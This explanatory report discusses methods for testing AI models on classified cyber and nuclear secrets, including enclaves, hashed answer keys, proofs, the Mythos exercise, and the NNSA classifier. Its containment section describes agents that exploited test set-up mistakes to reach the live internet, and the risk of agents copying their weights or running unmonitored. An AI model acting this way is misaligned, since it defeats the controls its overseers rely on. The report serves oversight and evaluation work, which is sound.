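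Testing a model on an unclassified machine and grading its answers on a classified one works best when the question is harmless and only the answer is secret. In the example of the backup program with a secret flaw, the evaluator can give the model a copy of the program and ask it to look for flaws. She then takes its answers to a classified machine and compares them with the agency's records, so the answer key never leaves the agency. This method works badly when the question contains the secret. She can't ask whether the model could complete an attack once it knew a particular secret step, because she would have to describe the step.

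Even a harmless question can reveal which product interests the agency. The tester could hide her interest by asking about 99 other products as well, so that an employee reading the log would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking the right one. She would have to ask the same follow-up questions about all 100, because following up on only one would reveal her interest. If each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, twelve attempts cost about $2,000 for one product and about $200,000 for 100, which an intelligence agency can afford. Decoys are harder to find when the secret concerns the layout of a foreign ministry's network.

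### When a classified answer appears on the wrong machine

Security staff call it a spill when classified information reaches a machine that isn't approved for it. Former intelligence officials told The New York Times that agencies risked exposing secrets if they used their unclassified networks to get around the chip shortage. A careless evaluator can cause a spill by including a secret in her question, and the model's answer can cause one even if the question contains nothing classified.

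The usual response to a spill is to isolate the machine, trace every copy, and wipe or destroy the storage. This is manageable with one laptop, but a company's AI service may have saved the answer in a request log, a misuse monitor's records, a backup and the input to an automatic grader, perhaps in several data centres. Destroying all those drives would also destroy other customers' data, so the government and the company would probably settle for deleting particular records. Any employee who has read the answer will still know it, though officials can ask her to promise not to share it.

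If the agency asks the company to delete one record, the company learns that the answer in it is important and probably correct. The agency could hide which record mattered by asking the company to delete the entire batch. It would first have to save a classified copy to keep the evidence of what the model can do. Deleting the records also doesn't change the model, which might still give a customer the same answer.

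A paragraph in the log of a government test could be classified while the same paragraph in a customer's chat might not be, because nobody produced the customer's copy for the government. The exception is a paragraph that contains Restricted Data.

Many spills of this kind would probably go unnoticed, because neither an outside evaluator nor the company would recognise the secret. The answer would stay in the logs with thousands of others.

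A spill can also happen on an approved machine. Suppose an agency tests a model on a network approved up to the Secret level, and the model describes a technique from a Top Secret compartment. The machine isn't approved to store that answer, and most of its users aren't authorized to read it. The agency should use a machine approved for the most sensitive answer it thinks the model could give, even if every question is less sensitive than that, which leaves even fewer chips to choose from.

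### What a model loses on an isolated network

A model being tested on a classified network can't search the web, download tools or look up a product's manual, as an attacker's AI agent could. Evaluators can copy software and manuals onto the network beforehand, but the copies go out of date, and the evaluators may leave out pages the model would have looked for. As a result, the test will tend to underestimate what the model could do for an attacker.

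The isolation is an advantage for knowledge tests because the model can't look up answers on the internet. If it describes a secret technique, it must have learned the technique in training, worked it out, or found it in the material the evaluators supplied.

Evaluators could estimate how much isolation reduces a model's performance by running the same unclassified tasks on the isolated network and on the company's service. If the model completes 80% of them with internet access and 50% without, isolation clearly reduces its performance, although the loss on classified tasks might be larger or smaller. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

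The isolated copy may also be out of date. Developers keep adjusting a model until its release, and each new version has to be transferred again. An agency that had tested only the weak early version of Mythos Preview, for instance, would have underestimated the released one. Evaluators can check that two sets of weights are identical by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each. But the public product also includes tools, instructions and safeguards outside the weights, and these can also change its performance.

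### Mythos and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

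Twelve days later, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing, its programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

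Warner described a completed break-in, while the official confirmed only the discovery of flaws. Both accounts could be true if Mythos exploited the flaws later, or if Warner compressed what he had heard. Warner spoke under his own name but was relaying what others had told him, and the official may have had reasons to play the matter down. Until someone publishes more, the safest conclusion is that Mythos quickly found some real weaknesses in classified systems. The number of systems covered by "almost all" is not public.

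The exercise tested the networks as much as the model. The Next Web pointed out that the agencies were probing their own defences. A fast result could mean that the model was very good, that the networks were poorly maintained, or both. To tell which, the agencies would need to give other models and a human team the same networks, starting access and time. If a much weaker model found the same flaws, that would mostly show that the networks were weak. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so such a comparison could well have embarrassed the networks' owners.

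The exercise still had one great advantage over a practice range, because nobody had designed these targets to be solvable. But it would be hard to repeat, because once the agencies repair the flaws, the next model faces a different test unless they have kept a copy of the old network.

Neither account says where Mythos was running. Officials would almost certainly classify a list of flaws in secret networks, so producing one on Anthropic's ordinary service would have caused a serious spill of classified information. The agencies therefore presumably ran Mythos in a classified environment. The Next Web's report that the NSA had permission to use it on classified networks makes this more plausible.

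### Containing the model during the test

A classified network protects secrets from outsiders, but a test puts an AI model that is capable of hacking inside the network. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling accidents when organisations train or test AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order required it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

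The practices concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes that the definition excludes actions an attacker has tricked the agent into taking. On a classified network, such actions could do just as much harm. The NSA (2026) called the guidance particularly important for people who protect national security systems, which include classified networks.

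Before a test, operators should give the agent access only to what its task requires, use disposable machines, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They should watch especially for ways the agent could copy its own weights or run where nobody is monitoring it. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up often, given Anthropic's summer incidents. In those incidents, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation, according to an opinion article by a security company's co-founder (TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). An air gap would have kept those agents off the public internet, but not away from other machines on the same classified network.

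During the test, operators should monitor the model, its harness, the machines and the network, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. They should also plant "canaries", decoys outside the agent's permitted area that raise an alarm if touched. If the agent sets one off, operators should stop it, pause similar agents and rebuild the affected machines. Before restarting, they should strengthen the controls and check that these would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

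The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported that the agencies also recommend using AI systems to attack these controls only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. By the same logic, an exercise like the one with Mythos should use a copy of a classified network where possible, since a mistake on the live network could interrupt real operations.

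Several practices are harder to follow in a classified test. Operators should preserve weights, logs and test environments so that investigators can reconstruct an incident, but after a spill the security staff want to wipe the machines that hold this evidence. They would first have to copy it to an approved system. Operators should also have a model from a different family check the facts, which takes more of the scarce chips approved for classified work. The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors, who would need clearances and access to the same secrets as the evaluators.

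## Running a hidden test on a hidden model

Wherever an agency runs a classified test, usually either the developer has to hand over its weights or the evaluator has to hand over her questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. Cryptographers and chipmakers have several techniques that could help, though some hide only the answers or only the weights.

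### Publishing a scrambled answer key

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions of a test of dangerous knowledge along with hashes of the answers. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, but nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole hash. Websites also store passwords as hashes. To take the test, a developer hashes its model's answer and compares the result with the published hash.

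Experts write the test in two rounds. First, each expert sends an auditor some questions and the hashes of the right answers. The auditor then passes the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers or leave a blank. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree, which checks the quality of the test without revealing the answers to the auditor. This would be awkward for secret techniques, because only a handful of people may know the technique and the need-to-know rule would stop most other experts from reading the question.

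A nearly correct answer produces a completely different hash from the correct one, so each question needs a narrow answer with one agreed spelling. The answer must also be hard to guess, because an attacker can hash one candidate after another until she finds a match. If the answer is a six-digit number, there are a million candidates. At one second per guess, a single processor can try them all in under 12 days, and a thousand processors can do it in about 17 minutes. On average, finding the answer takes half as long.

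Bricman recommended a deliberately slow hash function, with a setting that takes about a minute per guess on one core of a consumer computer. This barely inconveniences an honest tester, who hashes one answer per question. The attacker would need up to 23 months to find the answer on one core, but only 17 hours on a thousand cores. If the answer were yes or no, she would need at most two minutes on one core.

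Many questions about cyber secrets have few plausible answers. If a question asks which function of the backup program contains the secret flaw, and the program has 50,000 functions, an attacker with a thousand cores can try them all in 50 minutes. The attacker can also ask a language model to rank the functions by likelihood. If the right one is among the first hundred, a single core needs less than two hours. Bricman acknowledged this problem and suggested that a model whose repeated guesses find the answer could be said to have had some of the knowledge already, but that would not reassure an agency much. With a published hash, anyone, including the university tester, could find out whether a government was hiding her model's router method.

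Hashing works much better for secrets that nobody could guess. A leaked file might contain an access key of 20 random letters, which could take about 2 × 10²⁸ values. A model that produces the right key has almost certainly seen it in training. This test would be good at detecting leaks, but it would not measure hacking skill.

The questions stay public, and Bricman warned that they could draw attention to a dangerous subject. He suggested mixing in less sensitive questions as decoys, but these would also make the score less informative. A developer can also lie about its result. An agency can avoid most of these problems by keeping the key and grading submitted answers itself, since it can then refuse to grade a thousand guesses, but developers then have to ask the agency every time they want to test a model.

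### Locking both secrets inside a processor

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can put the model's weights and the test questions into the same enclave.

The protection starts with the chip. Its manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that authenticates the key. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A data-centre employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

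Before sending anything, both sides check which software the enclave is running, a procedure called remote attestation. The enclave hashes each layer of its software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The chip includes a random number from each side in the signed list, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one. Each side then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, either side can compile it and compute the expected hashes itself.

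The two sides must also approve the code for the test, because a malicious program could copy the questions or the weights into its output. Both may want to keep parts of their code secret. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets them hide those parts if an automatic check confirms that the hidden code calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Once both sides have approved the code, they send the weights and questions over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down. If it also grades the answers, it can release only the score.

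### What the pilots tested

OpenMined first tried this for AI evaluation in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio for AISI's secret questions. With everyone on a call together, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time. The pilot was a useful rehearsal, but neither side had a real secret at risk.

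Google DeepMind put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August. Two organisations tested the model on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work that supports enclaves. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used MLCommons benchmark prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

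According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The technical paper gives no scores. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so the enclave released much more than a score in that test.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the set-up. Rewriting the model's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google, the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions, also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is meant to protect data from a dishonest cloud provider unless the provider colludes with the chipmaker. AVERI could reasonably accept this arrangement for a benchmark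 of harmful prompts, but an intelligence agency would probably want a different cloud provider and its own way to check the attestation.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the possible reasons for confidentiality, but does not report any test.

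The published accounts of these projects do not mention classified questions or any official approval to put classified data in an enclave. Governments already send classified data across public networks using encryption they have approved, but an enclave has to decrypt the data inside the chip to use it. An official approving this would have to trust a commercial chip, and all the software in the enclave, with readable secrets in a company's data centre. Without official approval, sending in a classified question would probably count as a spill even if nobody could read it.

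### What an enclave costs

Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia rather than measuring it themselves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of an older type of enclave that could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models. The test used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (weights), compressed to fit.

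Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that is the ratio for the ordinary cores, and the correct figure from the paper's prices is about 48. The enclave also produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Doing without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, while the enclave only slightly more than doubled it again, which is why the H100's enclave matters so much.

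Frontier models are too big for one GPU, and Trask and colleagues leave GPU clusters to future work. Larger clusters also expose more activity to an observer. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model.

### Flaws in the enclave itself

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing, as well as active attacks and attacks that make the chip misidentify which part of memory it is using. Attestation doesn't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported, because a genuine chip with the flaw passes every check. An evaluator could make the result more trustworthy by repeating the test in enclaves from several manufacturers. But she would then have to send her questions to every enclave, and one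 broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

Intelligence agencies have a strong reason to keep flaws in enclaves secret, since one flaw could expose the data of every organisation that relies on the chip. An agency that knew of a flaw might refuse to use the enclave and be unable to explain why, or it might agree to the test knowing that it could read the developer's weights. The developer cannot rule this out, and the agency has a similar worry that foreign services could use a flaw to read its questions. The UK government would also have to trust American chipmakers, and the US government may know of flaws in their chips that it has not shared with the UK.

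Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help to contain models that are good at hacking. They write that if a model altered its weights or harness, the hashes would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic because, by their own description, the enclave hashes its software as it loads, so a later change to a running program could go unnoticed unless something keeps checking. A model that is good at finding flaws might also find one in the software of the enclave, which would also contain the secret questions.

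### Proving which model answered

Even if an agency sends harmless questions to a company's ordinary service, it can't be sure which model answers them, because the company could substitute a weaker one. A zero-knowledge proof can show which model answered without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights so that the company can't change them later. With each answer, it then sends a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced the answer from the given question.

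*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations, and the developer commits to all the intermediate values. The checker then tests the equations with random challenges, which a false proof would almost certainly fail. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes one way to keep the weights hidden during such checks. The proof covers a random sample of the committed weights, and the checker learns their positions but not their values. The developer has to store about 32 extra bytes per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

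Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to verify the proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proofs for the much smaller GPT-2 models on ordinary processors, and *Sable* (2026) compares several faster systems.

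| Model | Parameters | Proving time per token | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 33 seconds | 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | One A100 GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds (vendor's claim) | One H100 GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active per token | About 0.01 seconds | One H100 GPU | Calculated from *Sable* |

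The systems use different methods and prove slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. Still, proving times have fallen quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) said such proofs required too much computation to be practical for language models, and cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. That estimate assumed a separate proof of the whole calculation for each new token. Newer systems prove the complete answer at once, which would take about 13 minutes at the table's rate for that model. *Sable*'s own system is also fast, but it doesn't yet hide the weights, so it wouldn't suit a developer who wants to keep them secret.

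Proofs for long attacks still take a long time to compute. At 0.01 seconds per token, a proof for a full run of 100 million tokens on AISI's range The Last Ones would take more than 11 days on one H100. It would probably take longer in practice, because the rate comes from texts of only 1,024 tokens, and a model needs more computation per token as the text gets longer. The proof would also cover only what the model wrote, not whether the attack worked.

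A more basic problem for a hidden test is that the developer needs the question to produce the proof, so it can prove that its model answered honestly only after the evaluator has revealed what she asked. This makes proofs a good complement to sanitised questions and hashed answer keys. Bricman speculated that developers might one day use proofs to show that they had reported their scores truthfully.

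### Computing on data that neither side can read

In secure multi-party computation, two sides calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Each side splits its secret numbers into shares that look random. For example, if numbers wrap around to 0 after 99, an evaluator could split 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107 and wrap around to 7. She keeps one share and sends the other to the developer, who learns nothing from it. The two sides can add numbers by adding their shares separately. To multiply numbers, they have to exchange messages or prepare extra random numbers beforehand, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

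With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts her question and the developer runs the model on it without decrypting it. The developer sends back an encrypted answer that only the evaluator can decrypt. In principle this method suits the problem best, because the questions and weights both stay hidden and nobody has to trust a chipmaker.

Xia and colleagues note that both techniques keep data confidential but don't verify which model ran. A developer could run a weaker model on the encrypted question, and the evaluator could not tell from the answer. Adding a proof of which model ran would fix this but increase the overhead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that privacy-preserving tools in general probably have to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can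 rely on them at scale.

### Who writes the questions

All of these methods assume that somebody already has a good test. An enclave can hide a question about the backup program's flaw, but someone with access to the secret still has to write the question and the answer key. If she wants the enclave to release only a score, she has to do more work beforehand, because nobody will read the answers. A model might describe the flaw correctly by its effects without naming the function that contains it, and a simple automatic grader would mark the answer wrong. She could put a second model in the enclave as a grader, or have the answers sent back to her encrypted, as AVERI did, and read them on a classified machine.

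Execution tests are harder to hide. The target has to be in the enclave too, or the model's commands will reveal the attack to whoever runs the target. The developer also has to approve the evaluator's code, and if that code builds a machine with the secret weakness, the developer may learn the secret just by reading the code. PySyft's rule for blacked-out passages works much better for the arithmetic of AI models than for code that sets up a vulnerable network.

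Approvals could easily use up much of the government's 30 days with a covered frontier model. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, were the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still need all the parties to be online at once. An agency would do well to agree on the legal terms and approve the standard code before the model arrives, leaving only the weights and questions to load.

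An agency could also use these tools to look for its own leaked secrets in a developer's training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how outsiders used PySyft to investigate a non-public training dataset hosted by EleutherAI, an AI research group. If an enclave hid the search terms as well as the data, a cleared evaluator could search for distinctive phrases from leaked files without revealing them to the developer. A match would show that the developer had collected the leaked text, but the evaluator would still have to question the model to find out whether it had learned anything from that text.

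## The nuclear precedent

Anthropic and the NNSA ran the fullest publicly documented test of a commercial model for secret knowledge, without using enclaves or cryptographic proofs. NNSA specialists questioned Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless.

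### From a secret test to a public product

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that November. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The specialists tested whether the model could help people develop nuclear weapons. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to end in February 2025. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore doesn't know whether either model gave a dangerous answer.

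After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic moved from measuring the danger to reducing it, a process Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA first drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it be shared with Anthropic's team. For example, if testers had found that one line of questioning got useful answers out of the model, an indicator could describe what such a user seems to want without repeating the answers or confirming that they were correct.

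Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that works in real time. To test it, they needed examples of harmful and harmless conversations, but the NNSA had to keep some of its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they used synthetic (invented) prompts instead. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases of both kinds from example prompts the NNSA provided and ran them through the classifier. It sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier based on the NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

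A specialist may have to draw on secret knowledge to decide that a prompt is harmful, but she only has to send back a one-word label. Labeling prompts for a classifier is much easier to do safely than grading a model's answers, because the classifier only has to identify the kind of conversation, not whether an answer is right.

### What the test results show

The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Anthropic called the results preliminary.

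Together, these rates imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If the set was only slightly larger than 300, it had about 230 harmful prompts and 85 harmless ones, and the classifier missed 12 of the harmful ones. With numbers this small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. The lack of false alarms is even weaker evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 43% chance of flagging none in a sample of 85.

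A false-alarm rate of 1% would make most flags wrong, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and one in a thousand is worrying. The classifier would catch about 950 of those 1,000. If it also flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, and more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would have had to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

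A larger synthetic set would still have limits. Anthropic built the test cases from examples that the NNSA chose to share, so the cases probably omit the subjects the agency considers most sensitive. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data "provided clear examples", whereas real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds, so the final score may be too high unless the last round used new prompts. The company did not say whether it did.

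The NNSA could check performance on the most sensitive subjects by running the finished classifier on classified prompts in its own environment and telling Anthropic only how many the classifier missed. Anthropic doesn't mention such a check in its account.

### Results in live use

Anthropic deployed the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. It said the classifier worked well on that traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rate. The detection rate on live traffic would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

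In one of the two episodes Anthropic described, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these errors with hierarchical summarisation, a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context.

The other episode was an accidental blind test. Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is in one way better evidence than the synthetic set, since nobody wrote these prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent, and its red-teamers may not ask the questions that a foreign weapons programme would.

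How much the 5.2% miss rate matters depends on what Anthropic does with a flag. If it only blocked the flagged conversations, a user could keep rephrasing his question, and in 20 independent attempts he would have a 66% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. But those attempts would also set off about 19 flags, and Anthropic described the classifier as part of its system for identifying misuse. Such a system needs only one flag to catch a persistent user, provided that it covers his conversations.

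### Whether the model had secrets to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

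Her objection shows how little the published figures can prove. If the model could not have given useful answers to weapons questions, a classifier that catches 94.8% of those questions does little to stop anyone from building a bomb. The best evidence about what the model could answer is in the NNSA's secret findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model is dangerous enough to need the classifier.

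But secrets can also reach a model through leaks, or a model may work them out, as Livermore's physicists did from public sources. A project as long as theirs was probably far beyond Claude 3 Sonnet, so Khlaaf's objection is strongest for the models the NNSA tested in 2024 and gets weaker as models become better at long technical projects. A reassuring result for one model would also be weak evidence about its successors, so the NNSA would have to keep testing new ones. The classifier may have some value even if the model lacks the secrets, because someone who spends a week asking how to design a bomb is worth noticing.

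When Anthropic and the NNSA announced the project, Anthropic said that nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would find it hard to evaluate the risks alone. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that represent nuclear or radiological risks. On this reasoning, no one should assume that a model contains no secrets, and the people who know the secrets have to check. That justifies running the test, but it doesn't help outsiders learn what the test found.

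Before Anthropic announced the classifier, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) had argued more broadly that the AI industry borrows terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety cases" from older fields of engineering but changes their meaning and abandons the standards behind them. The paper contrasted this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society's decision-makers should judge how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

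Nobody appears to have set a comparable public limit for the nuclear classifier, so it is unclear whether missing 5.2% of harmful prompts is good enough. To set one, officials would need to estimate how often people try to misuse the model and how much a successful attempt helps them. The NNSA's secret findings probably contain the best evidence for the second estimate.

### How cyber secrets differ

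The NNSA holds nearly all US nuclear-weapons secrets, so it could write one list with a fairly complete view of the subject. Its weapons laboratories are Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, and classified nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The born-secret rule applies even to academics, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), and it also gives developers a strong reason to involve the agency.

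Cyber secrets are scattered among the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command, foreign services, and private groups such as the one whose exploits RAND studied. Compartments divide them further. A list from the NSA alone would leave out whatever the other agencies had not shared with it, and perhaps no official is allowed to see everything.

The NNSA had time to spend a year testing before it helped build defences, because the physics of the bomb doesn't change. A cyber agency would have to keep updating its list as flaws became public. Most of the exploits RAND studied stayed undisclosed for well over a year, so this difference is easy to exaggerate, but models that find thousands of flaws have probably shortened that time since the study.

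Weapons knowledge also overlaps much more with legitimate work in cyber security than in the nuclear field. A student of reactor engineering or a doctor using radioactive tracers rarely needs to know anything about weapon design, but security professionals routinely look for flaws and write exploits to show that the flaws are real. Many of the security experts who protested against the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models regularly used other AI models for security audits and training, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. In their letter, the experts called it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason".

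The number of conversations makes the overlap a bigger problem. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, whereas programming is among the most common uses of AI models. If 10,000 people discuss nuclear subjects and ten million ask for help with code, a false-alarm rate of 1% affects 100 people in the first group and 100,000 in the second. Partly for this reason, developers also limit who can use their strongest cyber models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

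A list of indicators would also reveal more about cyber secrets than about nuclear ones. Everyone knows that governments keep bomb designs secret, so the NNSA reveals little by listing weapon design as a concern. If a cyber agency listed questions about one backup program as a warning sign, it would reveal which program to search for a flaw. It could safely share a vaguer sign, such as a user who wants to stay hidden on somebody else's network, but Anthropic's engineers could have thought of that themselves. The agency is less likely to share an indicator the more it depends on a secret technique.

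Cyber evaluators have one large advantage in that they can run an exploit to see whether it works. Nobody can safely test a bomb design that way, so nuclear evaluators need the NNSA for far more of their judgements.

### What could carry over, and who has adopted it

Anthropic says that other national security fields can copy the partnership, and some parts would transfer well to cybersecurity. Synthetic prompts could protect customers' private source code just as they protected users' conversations. Reviewing several conversations together might help even more than it did with nuclear subjects, since a defender and a criminal may ask for the same exploit but use it differently over the following week.

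The exchange of labels would be harder to copy. An informed outsider could probably guess most of the NNSA's labels, so the agency reveals little by confirming them. A cyber agency's most useful labels would be the ones that surprised the developer, but those would also reveal the most. The agency could add decoys by also marking similar questions about other products as harmful, but a classifier trained on those labels would flag a lot of legitimate work.

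The method is therefore better suited to broad kinds of attack, such as tampering with industrial control systems, than to individual secret techniques. For secret techniques, an agency would do better to test the model itself in a classified environment and accept that it can tell the developer very little.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. This may be optimistic, because Anthropic said the NNSA could share the list with its team but did not say the list was unclassified. Other developers might therefore need cleared staff or a separate agreement. There is no clear public sign that any of them has adopted the classifier.

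OpenAI has the most visible comparable relationship with the nuclear laboratories. It had said that it could not fully test for nuclear risks without the Department of Energy. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* said that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety, and that the company expected broader safety work on nuclear and other weapons risks. OpenAI's models also run on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, their purpose is to help the three weapons laboratories with national security problems. This work gives the laboratories experience with the models, but it is different from testing whether the public could misuse them.

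It is unclear whether even the NNSA's work with Anthropic has continued. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

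The same dispute disrupted cyber work. The NSA lost access to Mythos in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). By August, the agency was reportedly using versions of the model experimentally. Cyber agencies that copy the NNSA's method should make agreements with several developers, so that a dispute with one doesn't end the testing.

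## The US and UK government programmes for secret cyber testing

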